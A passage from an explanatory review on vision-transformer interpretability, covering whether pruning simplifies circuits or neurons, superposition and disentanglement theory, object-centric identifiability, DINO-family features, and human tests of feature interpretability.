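Circuits that Zhang trained without a clamp show why one is needed. When Zhang then held the normalisation at the full model's scale, the original model's circuits lost 22.6 points of accuracy and the 90% model's lost 11.3. The original model's circuits had relied more on the amplification, so an unclamped comparison is biased. Without the clamp, the pruned models' circuits were slightly smaller on average than the original's, though the difference was within the margin of error. Pruning therefore doesn't clearly shrink circuits with or without the clamp, but the finding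 that it slightly enlarges them depends on accepting the clamp.

Circuits also have to be equally faithful before their sizes mean much, since almost any circuit can be made smaller by letting it make more mistakes. Zhang ranked the nodes in each circuit and kept the smallest number that reached the same fidelity in every model. The measure of fidelity was Cohen's kappa:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

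Simple agreement would overrate the circuits of weak models. Suppose 50 of 100 test images show zebras, but a heavily pruned model recognises only 30 of them. A circuit that never outputs "zebra" agrees with that model on 70 images, yet its kappa is 0. The choice of measure matters at 90% sparsity, where the distilled model's circuits used 14.2% of the nodes when Zhang matched agreement and 15.9% when Zhang matched kappa.

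Three other choices turned out to matter:

- **What the switches aim for.** If the switches learn from the labels, they can build a rule that the model doesn't follow. Zhang asked for circuits that would assign images of an unrelated class to the target class, as if pianos were zebras, and got 92.9% accuracy on new images using 19% of the original model's nodes. Choosing nodes is itself a kind of training. The November circuits instead had to reproduce the model's own decisions, right or wrong.
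- **How much the circuit has to do.** A circuit that must sort images into all 1,000 classes includes machinery that every class needs. Under an extraction of this kind, the nodes common to at least 90% of the class circuits made up 11.9% of the original model and 25.0% of the 90% model. With circuits that decide only between one class and the rest, the figures were 2.7% and 3.1%. The two extractions differed in other ways too, so the task doesn't necessarily explain the whole gap.
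- **The order of the training images.** When all images of the target class came before the others in every epoch, the distilled 90% model's circuits were 6.1 points larger than the original's. With shuffled images, they were 1.5 points larger.

Even with all of this in place, there is no single circuit to find. When Zhang ran the extraction twice with the images in the same order, the two circuits were similar in size but shared only some of their nodes. Żukowska and colleagues also found that circuits from repeated runs for one class overlapped only partly, and they suggest that a ViT contains several routes to the same answer. A circuit's absolute size also depends partly on the extraction settings. Zhang reduced the original model's circuits from 20.6% to 7.5% of the nodes by raising λ fourfold, so sizes are informative only when compared under the same settings.

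Language models can have this problem too. A replication of Gao and colleagues' work, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, presents evidence that the circuits in their models do not match what those models compute.

### Do the circuits pick out anything real?

Zhang used a restoration test to check whether the circuits capture anything about the model, because if they don't, that could explain why they show no improvement. Zhang pruned the original model to 70% in one step, without finetuning, which hurt performance on many classes. For each class, Zhang then restored removed weights that connect nodes in that class's circuit, about 3.6% of the weights in the model's blocks on average, and measured how much of the lost log-probability for the correct class came back.

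Restoring the class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage from Wanda. None of the controls undid more than 42%, and these included circuits of other classes, random sets of nodes, and weights from outside the circuit with similar pruning scores. Class-specific weights can also be found by recomputing the Wanda scores on images of that class, which takes less compute, but restoring those weights undid only 65% of the damage.

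This is good evidence that the circuits identify weights the model relies on to recognize a class. But it validates the circuits of the original model, not those of the pruned models, and it doesn't show what any node represents.

The circuits do contain a trace of semantic structure. Żukowska and colleagues found that the circuits for two breeds of corgi shared many more connections with each other than with the circuit for revolvers. Zhang compared circuits across 13 groups of classes, such as birds and vehicles, and found that circuits for classes in the same group overlapped slightly more than circuits from different groups, by 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pruning left this difference almost unchanged.

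Zhang also tested whether the classes whose circuits shrank most under pruning gained the most selective neurons, as they should have if smaller circuits meant clearer units. The correlations were weak, between −0.14 and +0.14 for circuit size in nodes.

### Earlier studies of pruned networks

The negative result has precedents in CNNs. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) asked whether pruning would clear away clutter and expose a simpler function, squeeze concepts together, or make no difference. They pruned ResNet-50 in rounds of 20% and applied network dissection to 2,048 units in its last group of layers. The number of interpretable units and the number of different concepts they detected stayed about the same until only 16.8% of the weights were left, then declined along with accuracy.

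Zhang scores neurons only against ImageNet classes. Network dissection fills this gap by also scoring them against textures, parts and materials, and pruning neither helped nor hurt on that measure either.

von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, seem to confirm this for GoogLeNet, another CNN. They used an automatic score that estimates how easily an observer could tell which images will activate a unit after seeing examples. Its correlation with the share of weights removed was only 0.092. However, networks with an accuracy of 0.1%, which is chance level on ImageNet, also scored highly. As von Rad and Seuffert point out, a network that mostly distinguishes colours can be useless and still predictable. The study is better evidence about the score than about pruning.

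The main evidence on the other side comes from Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) at the University of Turin. In *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, they looked for "sweet spots", levels of sparsity at which both accuracy and interpretability improve. They measured interpretability by how much of a heatmap falls on the object, using outlines drawn by people. ResNet18 had a sweet spot at 15% sparsity and ResNet50 at 25.8%. Swin, a transformer, had a partial one at 50%, where one of the measures got worse. ViT-B/32, the model most like Zhang's, had none. Its attention maps held steady, but heatmaps made with another method, integrated gradients, got worse as sparsity increased.

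ViT-B/32 did have sweet spots, at 40%, 60% and 90% sparsity, on a different test that uses the similarity between patches to find objects without labels. Three separate peaks along one curve could easily be noise, and ruling that out would take several training runs at each sparsity level.

Longer training could also explain the sweet spots. Cassano and colleagues repeated the full training schedule after each round of pruning, so their pruned models had trained for longer than the unpruned ones. Zhang's control shows that even two extra epochs can change heatmap scores considerably. Von Rad and Seuffert trained an unpruned GoogLeNet for another 50 epochs and found that the extra training explained some but not all of the accuracy gain seen after pruning. Without a similar check on the heatmaps, it is hard to know how much of the Turin result is due to sparsity.

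The results don't necessarily conflict, because a heatmap can move onto the zebra while the units behind it stay as polysemantic as before. If the sweet spots are real, pruning can slightly improve one kind of semantic structure by confining activity more closely to objects, mainly in CNNs and at low sparsity.

### From a failed method to a proposal

The reasoning behind the suggestion that closed Zhang's March version has three steps:

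1. Pruning a trained ViT does not simplify its decisions or make its units more meaningful.
2. Neither the pruning score nor the finetuning rewards units for having a meaning.
3. Semantic structure may therefore need a training objective or an architecture that does reward it.

The evidence for the first step is good but narrow. Both of Zhang's models are supervised DeiT models trained on ImageNet, and a self-supervised model or one trained on captions might respond differently. For DeiT-B, the circuit comparison covers only 20 classes. The pruning is *unstructured*, so it removes individual weights and keeps every unit. Removing whole attention heads or MLP units could have a different effect, as Frankle and Bau note for the filters of a CNN.

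The second step is true, since Wanda's formula contains only weights and activation sizes, and the finetuning loss contains only predictions. But it explains the failure only if structure has to be rewarded to appear, which isn't generally the case. DINO's attention maps follow the outlines of objects, and DeiT-III's circuits overlap for related classes, though neither model was trained with a reward for this. Since ordinary training produces some structure as a by-product, pruning could have done so too. Experiments found that it didn't, and the missing reward is a plausible but undemonstrated explanation.

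The third step is the weakest, because pruning is only one post-hoc method and its failure is little evidence against the others. Sparse autoencoders, another post-hoc method, find units that are more focused on single concepts than a model's own neurons are. Pruning could also use a score that measures meaning, for example by keeping the weights that make the images that most strongly activate a unit resemble each other. Zhang's experiments don't rule out that this would work.

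Even if every post-hoc method failed, it wouldn't follow that building semantic structure into a model works. If recognising 1,000 kinds of object requires units that mix concepts, pruning would fail as it did in Zhang's experiments, and so would a loss term that penalises mixing, unless the model gave up accuracy. We therefore can't infer from the pruning results that a better training objective exists. They are a reason to look for one, but evidence that it works has to come from models trained with it.

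The November version's narrower hypothesis is that training can organise a computation in ways that pruning cannot. This hypothesis has the advantage that an experiment could refute it. The natural test, which Zhang names, is to train a sparse ViT from scratch and compare it with a pruned one. The two models would need equal sparsity and similar accuracy, and the comparison would need the same precautions with circuits.

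Frankle and Bau's experiment comes close to that test. After each round of pruning, they reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training and retrained the sparse network. Training could therefore have reorganised the computation around the missing connections, but the number of interpretable units did not rise. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those detected the same concept as before.

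That is some evidence against the hypothesis, but it isn't conclusive. The network was a CNN, and a trained dense network determined which weights to keep, so the sparse network may have inherited much of its organisation from the dense one. A ViT that is sparse from its first training step would have no dense network to inherit from.

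## Is there a reason in principle to expect training to separate concepts?

There is no reason in general to expect training to separate concepts. Ordinary training scores a network's outputs, and many different arrangements of its units produce the same outputs. Units can end up mixing concepts either because mixed and separate units give the same loss or because mixing lowers it. If the loss is the same, a designer only has to add a slight preference for separate units, which may not reduce accuracy or require extra neurons. If mixing lowers the loss, separating the concepts means accepting lower accuracy or using more neurons.

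### Two descriptions of the same photographs

The clearest example of training that doesn't favor separate concepts comes from research on *disentangled* representations, in which each factor that varies in the data changes a single unit. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unsupervised learning cannot single out such a representation without assumptions about both the model and the data.

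Suppose a set of photographs varies in only two ways, the contrast of a zebra's stripes (z₁) and the brightness of the sky (z₂). The two are independent, and each follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate them by 45 degrees:

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

v = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

Both u and v have variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. For Gaussian variables like these, zero covariance implies independence, so the pair (u, v) has the same distribution as (z₁, z₂). But u and v each mix the two factors. If the stripe contrast rises from 0 to 1 and the sky stays at 0, u rises from 0 to 0.71 and v falls from 0 to −0.71.

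If one program draws the photographs from z₁ and z₂, another could take u and v, undo the rotation to recover z₁ and z₂, and draw the same photographs equally often. A learner that sees only the photographs can't tell which program produced them, however many it sees. Units that separate stripes from sky mix u and v, and vice versa. People find stripes and sky the more natural pair, but the photographs contain no evidence for preferring it.

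The theorem applies to any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density. Infinitely many invertible transformations of these factors make each new variable depend on every original factor while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Rotation alone does this only in special cases, such as Gaussians. With uniformly distributed factors, one can transform each factor into a Gaussian, rotate them together, and transform the results back to uniform.

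The theorem concerns arbitrary data, but real images may have structure that a suitable model could exploit. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may naturally converge on the disentangled solution. The theorem also doesn't directly apply to a supervised ViT or to CLIP, because labels and captions provide information that the photographs alone lack.

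Some representations inside those models can also be rotated without changing any prediction, though. For example, the next step can undo a rotation of a ViT's final CLS token, as with the CNN layer that Bau and colleagues rotated. An MLP's hidden units do have a privileged basis, because each goes through a nonlinear function separately. According to *Toy Models of Superposition*, this encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

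Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets of simple images, using six loss functions designed to encourage disentanglement. The choice of loss function explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Accounting for the strength of the penalty as well raised this to 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. They found no reliable way to recognise the good runs without labels. So one well-organised model trained with a new loss term is weak evidence that the term was responsible.

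### When mixing lowers the loss

Superposition gives training a positive reason to mix features. *Toy Models of Superposition* studies it with a network that has to squeeze a list of features x into a shorter list h and then recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature is zero with some probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error, weighted by the importance Iᵢ of each feature:

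L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

The smallest case is the single neuron from the earlier example. The network can store only the stripes (s) and output a constant for the piano keys (k), or it can store both as h = s − k. If each feature is present with probability p and both are equally important, the expected loss is p/3 − p²/4 for storing one feature and p²/3 for storing both.

| How often each feature is present | Loss from storing one | Loss from packing both |
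|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| Half the time | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 1% of the time | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Packing fails only when both features appear together, and the probability of that shrinks with the square of p, the probability that each feature appears. The loss from ignoring a feature shrinks only in proportion to p. In this comparison, packing gives a lower loss than ignoring a feature whenever p is below 4/7, and for rare features the loss is about 100 times lower.

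Larger toy networks behave the same way. When five features were always present, a network with two dimensions gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two opposing pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

A simplified form of the loss shows what the network is balancing. If Wᵢ is the direction that stores feature i, then for a network without the ReLU the loss behaves like

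Σ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

where the second sum runs over pairs of different features. The first term falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises when their directions overlap. Without a ReLU, storing more features than there are dimensions never pays. With one, overlap that pushes an output below zero costs nothing when a single feature is active, because the ReLU sets the output to zero anyway.

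A ViT trained on ImageNet seems to meet the conditions for packing. If the 1,000 classes are equally common, a feature specific to one class is useful in about 0.1% of images. The final token of the smallest standard ViT has 768 numbers, too few for every class to have its own dimension, let alone every texture and part.

Adding a penalty λ‖h‖₁ on the hidden activations easily removes superposition from the toy networks, but it raises the loss, roughly because the network stops representing its least important features. *Toy Models of Superposition* suggests that this increase could be large in a real model if the number of neurons is fixed. In practice, though, the limit is usually computation. A *mixture-of-experts* model divides its neurons into blocks and runs only a few of them on each input, so it can have many more neurons for a similar amount of computation. Superposition might then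 be less useful, although it is unclear how far this can go.

### Same loss, different neurons

A network can sometimes use separate neurons for separate features without performing worse. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) generated data with 512 features, about eight of them present at a time, and used a fixed random matrix to compress the features into 64 numbers. They then trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recover the original values. They switched on each feature alone and called a neuron monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response.

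Networks trained with different learning rates (the size of each training step) reached indistinguishable losses but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features each had exactly one monosemantic neuron, and five had two. At low rates, many neurons were polysemantic, and most of those responded to most of the features.

The monosemantic neurons had a negative *bias*, a constant added to a neuron's input. A ReLU neuron with a negative bias stays at zero until its input is large enough, so weak interference from other features doesn't activate it. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started all the biases near −1 and let them drift towards zero during the first half of training. The networks then became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with no meaningful increase in loss. An L1 penalty on the activations, the method from *Toy Models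 of Superposition*, made the networks at best similarly monosemantic and led to a higher loss.

These results fit the superposition account because the networks had twice as many neurons as features. The more monosemantic networks had slightly higher losses with 256 to 512 neurons, and slightly lower losses with more than 512. So mixing features within neurons helps when neurons are scarce and makes little difference when they are plentiful. Nobody knows how many features a ViT layer needs, so it is hard to say which case applies.

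Steering has limits even in toy networks. In a second task, recovering absolute values, the negative starting bias wasn't enough by itself. Monosemantic neurons nearly disappeared when the average number of features present reached about twice the number of input dimensions. Extra neurons also require more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce this by randomly removing connections before training, but even modest sparsity raised the loss significantly.

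Ordinary training can also favour separate neurons for separate concepts. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer MLPs, without cluster labels, on artificial data with 25 clusters, each with its own rule for the output. With GELU, the activation function standard ViTs use, about 78% of the active neurons had weights aligned with a single cluster, and 46% of those got more than half of their activation energy from that cluster. With ReGLU, which multiplies two signals together, the figures were 44% and 96%. So about 35% of active GELU neurons and 42% of active ReGLU neurons met both criteria. "More than half" is a much weaker standard than Jermyn and colleagues' 99.9%, and natural images don't come in such well-separated clusters. Still, the experiment shows that changing the activation function can affect how well neurons separate the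 clusters.

Evidence from large language models is harder to interpret. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (Yan, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) disputes an earlier suggestion that reducing monosemanticity improves performance. Yan, Xiang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between monosemanticity and model size. When they trained models on human preferences with an added penalty on correlated activations, they report, monosemanticity increased and results on the preference task improved. However, one of their main proxies for monosemanticity is how dissimilar the activations for different inputs are, and a rotation that mixes the neurons would not change this. The better results are therefore only indirect evidence that separating concepts helps.

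### What it takes to prove separation

A theorem that guarantees separation needs assumptions that rule out the alternatives. Researchers call a factor *identifiable* if every model that fits the data under those assumptions recovers it, up to some stated ambiguity.

One such theorem concerns *contrastive learning*, which trains an encoder to give similar vectors to related inputs, such as two versions of a photograph, and dissimilar vectors to unrelated ones. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021) proves that an encoder minimising a common contrastive loss recovers the underlying factors up to an *orthogonal transformation*, meaning a rotation or reflection. The proof assumes that the factors are spread uniformly over a sphere, and that the factors of a related input cluster around those of the original input with the same spread in every direction.

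Natural images plausibly violate both assumptions. Zebras appear with savannas far more often than with pianos, so combinations of factors aren't equally likely. The usual ways of producing a second version of an image, such as cropping and changing colours, alter some factors greatly but don't change the object's identity.

Even if the assumptions held, training would determine the features only up to the rotation from the zebra example, so stripes and sky could still share neurons. Non-negative contrastive learning tries to remove this ambiguity by forbidding negative feature values. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) presents a separate identifiability result for training on labels.

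Other theorems aim to separate whole objects instead of single factors. Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, describe a scene with one group of variables, or *slot*, for each object. They make two main assumptions about how slots produce an image:

- **Compositionality.** Each pixel depends on at most one slot.
- **Irreducibility.** No object divides into two parts that share no information. The head and legs of a zebra, for example, both depend on where the zebra is.

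Under these assumptions, if a model encodes the image without losing information and its decoder lets each pixel depend on only one slot, then each slot must contain exactly one object. A slot that held parts of two zebras wouldn't have room for everything needed to draw both parts. Some of that information would have to go into another slot, and a pixel would then depend on two slots, violating the assumptions. Objects don't have to be statistically independent, so the result still holds if coffee cups appear mainly on tables.

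The requirement on the decoder can become a loss term. The term measures how strongly each pixel responds to each slot, multiplies the responses for every pair of slots, and adds up the products over all pixels. The total is zero only if no pixel depends on two slots. Optimising this term directly takes a lot of computation for images, because the term itself contains derivatives of the decoder.

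Brady and colleagues acknowledge that reflections, translucent objects, and pixels on the border between overlapping objects break compositionality. The theorem also requires the model's slots to have exactly as many dimensions as the true ones, and nobody knows that number for a photograph. In their experiments on images of simple shapes, slots with spare dimensions seemed to store information about other objects too, though the decoder apparently ignored it.

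Later theorems relax some of these conditions or add guarantees. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) proves that an autoencoder also handles new combinations of objects if its decoder has the right structure and its encoder stays consistent with the decoder. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) allows objects to interact, as when a cylinder is reflected in a cube, as long as the interactions between objects are simpler than those within them. It measures complexity by the order of the derivatives involved, and its proofs recover the 2023 result as the case with no interaction between objects.

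They also turned the 2024 theory into a training objective for a transformer-based autoencoder. One term penalises pixels for attending to several slots, and another limits how much information the slots hold. The scores in the table measure, in per cent, how far each pixel depends on a single slot. The Sprites dataset contains flat shapes on a black background, and CLEVR6 contains rendered solid objects.

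| Training of the transformer | Sprites | CLEVR6 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither penalty | 57.0 | 54.8 |
| Attention penalty only | 73.8 | 51.6 |
| Information penalty only | 92.8 | 80.3 |
| Both | 95.0 | 83.8 |

This is direct evidence that a training objective can produce object structure in a transformer with no special slot layer. However, most of the gain came from limiting information, and a model with slot attention and a decoder that draws each slot separately scored higher on CLEVR6, at 95.3.

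None of these object theorems covers a ViT that only classifies. They require a model that retains enough information to reconstruct the image, whereas a classifier can discard parts of the image, such as the sky. They also don't establish how a model arranges information within a slot. A zebra's stripes and position could still share neurons in a model that perfectly separates the zebra from the lion next to it.

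### Removing mixture or moving it

A design can make neurons look cleaner without removing the mixture. The best-documented warning comes from language models. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function in the MLPs of Anthropic's language models with SoLU (softmax linear unit):

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The activation function multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax share. The shares add up to 1, and the largest inputs get most of the total. A feature with its own neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), therefore passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread over several neurons shrinks, so (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This is a reason to expect training to give features their own neurons.

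SoLU alone made neurons seem much more interpretable, but the models performed as if they were 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm step after it restored the performance. Evaluators who didn't know which model a neuron came from looked for a single theme in the text that activated it most strongly. In models with up to 40 layers, they found a theme for about 60% of SoLU neurons and 35% of ordinary ones. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the figures were 42% and 33%.

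LayerNorm probably restored the performance partly by restoring the mixed features. For example, a feature might be spread over 100 neurons, with a value of 1 in half of them and −1 in the others. SoLU shrinks these values to about 0.018 and −0.002. LayerNorm then subtracts the mean and rescales, which brings them back to 1 and −1. The next layer therefore receives the whole pattern, even though it is almost invisible in the neurons before LayerNorm.

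Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, it had many more weak activations on unrelated text. One of the researchers sorted the examples by hand and without blinding, so the evidence is only suggestive. They later became more pessimistic about their interpretability measure because a neuron's strongest activations reveal little about what it does when weakly active.

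A new activation function or sparsity penalty in a ViT could have the same side effect, because LayerNorm also amplified weak signals in Zhang's circuits.

Mixture can also move elsewhere. In Jermyn and colleagues' steered networks with 64 input dimensions, 65 neurons remained highly polysemantic while most of the others became clean. In the object-centric models, mixture moved into spare slot dimensions that don't affect the picture. Whether this matters depends on the purpose. SoLU helps someone find a stripes neuron even if other features are hidden, but it doesn't help them rule out that a skin-cancer classifier relies on rulers, because the ruler feature could be among those hidden.

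To tell whether training has removed the mixing of concepts within neurons or only moved it elsewhere, a researcher has to examine the neurons across their full range of activation, at the point where their output enters the next layer. A direct test would be to set the weak activations to zero before LayerNorm and measure accuracy again. If accuracy falls sharply, the model was relying on signals that the neurons' apparent concepts don't account for.

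## Do common pretraining objectives already produce semantic structure?

Common pretraining objectives already give ViTs some semantic structure, mainly about objects. Self-supervised ViTs learn a good deal about which patches belong together without training on object outlines. But people often find the individual features in these models hard to understand. In a 2026 study, participants did better with the features of an ordinary supervised ViT than with those of four newer models, two of them from the DINO family.

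### Object outlines from DINO

In DINO, the student has to match the teacher's output for a different crop of the same photograph. As *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* describes, the teacher receives only large crops, which typically cover more than half of the image, while the student also receives small ones. Each network converts its output into a probability distribution over K categories that nobody has defined. The student then minimises

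−Σ P_teacher(k) log P_student(k)

summed over pairs of different crops. If the student sees only a zebra's head and the teacher sees the whole animal, the student has to produce the teacher's output from the head alone. This favours features that the crops share, and those often belong to the object.

The student could also match the teacher if both gave the same output for every image. DINO prevents this by subtracting a running average from the teacher's output, so that no category can dominate, and by sharpening the teacher's distribution, so that it can't become uniform.

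This loss doesn't use object outlines, yet in the last layer the CLS token attends mostly to patches on the main objects. To measure this, the researchers kept the patches that made up 60% of the attention and compared them with hand-drawn outlines from PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard dataset. The table shows the overlap (IoU, in per cent) for small ViTs.

| Patch size | Random baseline | Supervised | DINO |
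|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 22.0 | 27.3 | 45.9 |
| 8 pixels | 21.8 | 23.7 | 44.7 |

The supervised ViTs barely beat the random baseline. However, *Teaching Matters* (2022) compared attention maps at every depth and found that those of supervised ViTs and CLIP are much worse than self-supervised ones in late layers but more comparable in early and middle layers. One possible reason for the late-layer gap is that a classifier's CLS token only has to gather enough evidence to predict the label. A patch of stripes may be enough to identify a zebra, so attention in the last layers doesn't have to cover the rest of the animal.

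The same study found that MoCo, MAE and BEiT, three other self-supervised methods, produce maps about as good as DINO's. MAE hides patches and learns to reconstruct their pixels, so matching crops can't be the only objective that leads to outlines. Architecture can contribute too. CRATE, a transformer with redesigned layers, produces outlines under ordinary supervision.

### Artefact tokens and registers

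DINOv2, a larger successor to DINO, adds a loss that trains the student to predict the teacher's representations of individual patches hidden from the student. A linear classifier can segment images well using DINOv2's patch tokens. But *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports that DINOv2 fails to discover objects without labels, partly because of artefacts in those tokens.

The best-known artefact is a small number of patch tokens with unusually large norms (vector lengths). They appear in areas with little information, such as a plain sky, and can attract far more attention than is useful. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) retrained DINOv2 with four *registers*, extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. In the retrained model, all the high-norm tokens were registers, not patches. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) describes registers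 as placeholders that let a network compute internally without altering the image tokens.

Adding registers, a very small architectural change, can clean up a ViT's patch tokens, although the unusual activity moves to the registers instead of disappearing. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the outliers to particular neurons and edits their activations in a trained model to mimic registers, without retraining. Since editing a trained model can have a similar effect, registers are weak evidence that structure has to come from design.

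### Gram anchoring in DINOv3

Siméoni and colleagues found a different problem when they trained DINOv3, whose largest version has 6.7 billion parameters. Its classification accuracy kept improving throughout training, but segmentation from its patch tokens got worse after about 200,000 steps and eventually fell below its early level. Patch tokens were becoming more similar to the CLS token, and a patch on an object increasingly resembled unrelated patches elsewhere in the image. Registers couldn't fix this, because the model already had them and its token norms were stable.

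The remedy, *Gram anchoring*, is a loss term that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier copy of the model:

L_Gram = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

The rows of X_S are the student's patch tokens, each scaled to length 1, and the rows of X_G are those of the earlier copy. Each entry of XXᵀ is then the cosine similarity of two patches, and the loss sums the squared differences between the student's entries and the earlier copy's. If two zebra patches have a similarity of 0.9 in the earlier copy and 0.6 in the student, that entry adds 0.09 to the loss.

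Siméoni and colleagues applied the term only after a million training steps, and segmentation improved within the next 10,000. Results improved further when they fed images at twice the resolution to the earlier copy of the model, then shrank its feature maps to the usual size. The segmentation scores below are mean IoU on ADE20K, a dataset of scenes with labelled regions.

| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation |
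|---|---|---|
| Without Gram anchoring | 88.2% | 50.3 |
| With Gram anchoring | 88.0% | 53.6 |
| With Gram anchoring at double resolution | 88.0% | 55.7 |

A linear classifier on frozen patch tokens scored 55.9 with the finished model, 49.5 with DINOv2, and 42.7 with SigLIP 2, which learns from captions.

This is one of the clearest cases of a loss term producing the structure its designers wanted, and it lowered classification accuracy by only about 0.2 points. But the term preserves structure that an earlier stage of training produced. It also doesn't make individual neurons meaningful, because a rotation that mixes the features for stripes and sky across neurons leaves the similarities between patches unchanged.

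### Which patches belong together?

An attention map can cover two zebras without separating them. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether patch tokens also contain the information needed to tell objects apart. They trained a small *probe*, a classifier that takes two patch tokens x and y from a frozen ViT and estimates the probability that they belong to the same object:

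P(same object) = σ(xᵀWy + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and W and b are learned. Always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time.

| Model | Best accuracy of the probe | Gain over always answering "different" |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large | 90.2% | 17.6 points |
| Supervised, large | 84.2% | 11.6 points |
| CLIP, large | 82.9% | 10.3 points |
| MAE, large | 76.3% | 3.7 points |

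The objective seems to matter a lot, though these models also differ in training data. MAE's weak result is surprising because its attention maps cover objects about as well as DINO's. Finding the main object is evidently a different ability from tracking which patches belong to which object.

The information is also spread across many neurons. A probe that could compare each dimension of x only with the same dimension of y did worse than one that could combine dimensions freely. Inspecting DINOv2's neurons one at a time would therefore miss much of what the second probe finds.

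Li and colleagues then tested whether the network uses this information. They took the part of each DINOv2 token that the probe relies on and shuffled it among the patches of an image. DINO's training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675, and the score for segmenting separate objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2. This suggests that the information helps with the training objective, but the shuffling may have damaged other information too. Li and colleagues don't claim to have shown a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks.

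How well does the network keep a whole object together? In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, Singal (2026) found that the probe's estimate for two patches of one object falls with the distance d between them:

P(same object) ≈ a·e^(−d/λ) + c

For DINOv3 on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, λ was about 5.5 patches, so the part that depends on distance halved roughly every four patches. The average estimate fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. In a separate test on ADE20K, the probe correctly matched 97.5% of pairs within the smallest objects and 61.6% within the largest.

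Singal points out that some decline is unsurprising because neighbouring patches tend to have similar features anyway. The more telling result is that the part that doesn't decline seems to follow an object's class. Even at matched distances, the probe was 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, while a simple similarity threshold showed a gap of only about 5 or 6 points. A herd of zebras is therefore a hard case, because the representation may link parts of neighbouring zebras while only weakly connecting the nose and tail of one large zebra.

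### Why the older human test was unreliable

These results show that a probe can recover objects from a ViT, but they don't show whether people can understand its features. Earlier studies tested people's understanding with a *forced-choice* task. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and images that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it.

Participants can often answer by elimination. If the weakly activating images show corn, a new picture of corn is probably the wrong answer, whatever the unit responds to. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured how much elimination helps by replacing the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal little or nothing about the unit. Accuracy was still 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, compared with the 50% expected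 if elimination didn't help.

ResNet-50 originally scored 83% and the ViT 80%. Against the new baselines, the ViT is about 26 points above and ResNet-50 about 23, so the bias was large enough to reverse their ranking.

### Pointing at features and naming them

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks and applied them to six ViTs. Two were supervised, a ViT-S and a larger ViT-B. The other four were DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, all about the size of ViT-B.

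They trained an SAE on the last-layer patch tokens of each model, with ten times as many units as the token has dimensions. Then they chose 559 ImageNet images from different broad classes and, for each image, found the three SAE features that contributed most to a linear classifier's prediction. They excluded features active on more than 10% of patches, which left between 545 and 1,305 different features per model.

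For each feature, participants saw nine photographs that activated it strongly, heatmaps showing where it was active, and a synthetic image designed to activate it. In the pointing task, they clicked where they expected the feature in a new photograph. In the naming task, they described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

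The pointing score, or *localisability*, depends on how the clicked pixel ranks in the feature's heatmap. If p is the share of pixels with lower values than the clicked one, and m is the share with values below the map's average, then

s = 0.5 · p/m, if p < m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

Suppose a feature is active only on a zebra's head, so that 80% of pixels have below-average activation. A click on a pixel with higher activation than 95% of the others scores 0.875. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance because a pixel of average activation scores 0.5, but random clicks on this map would average only 0.35. Random clicks therefore score lower on confined features than on diffuse ones, so guessing can't explain why models with more confined features did better.

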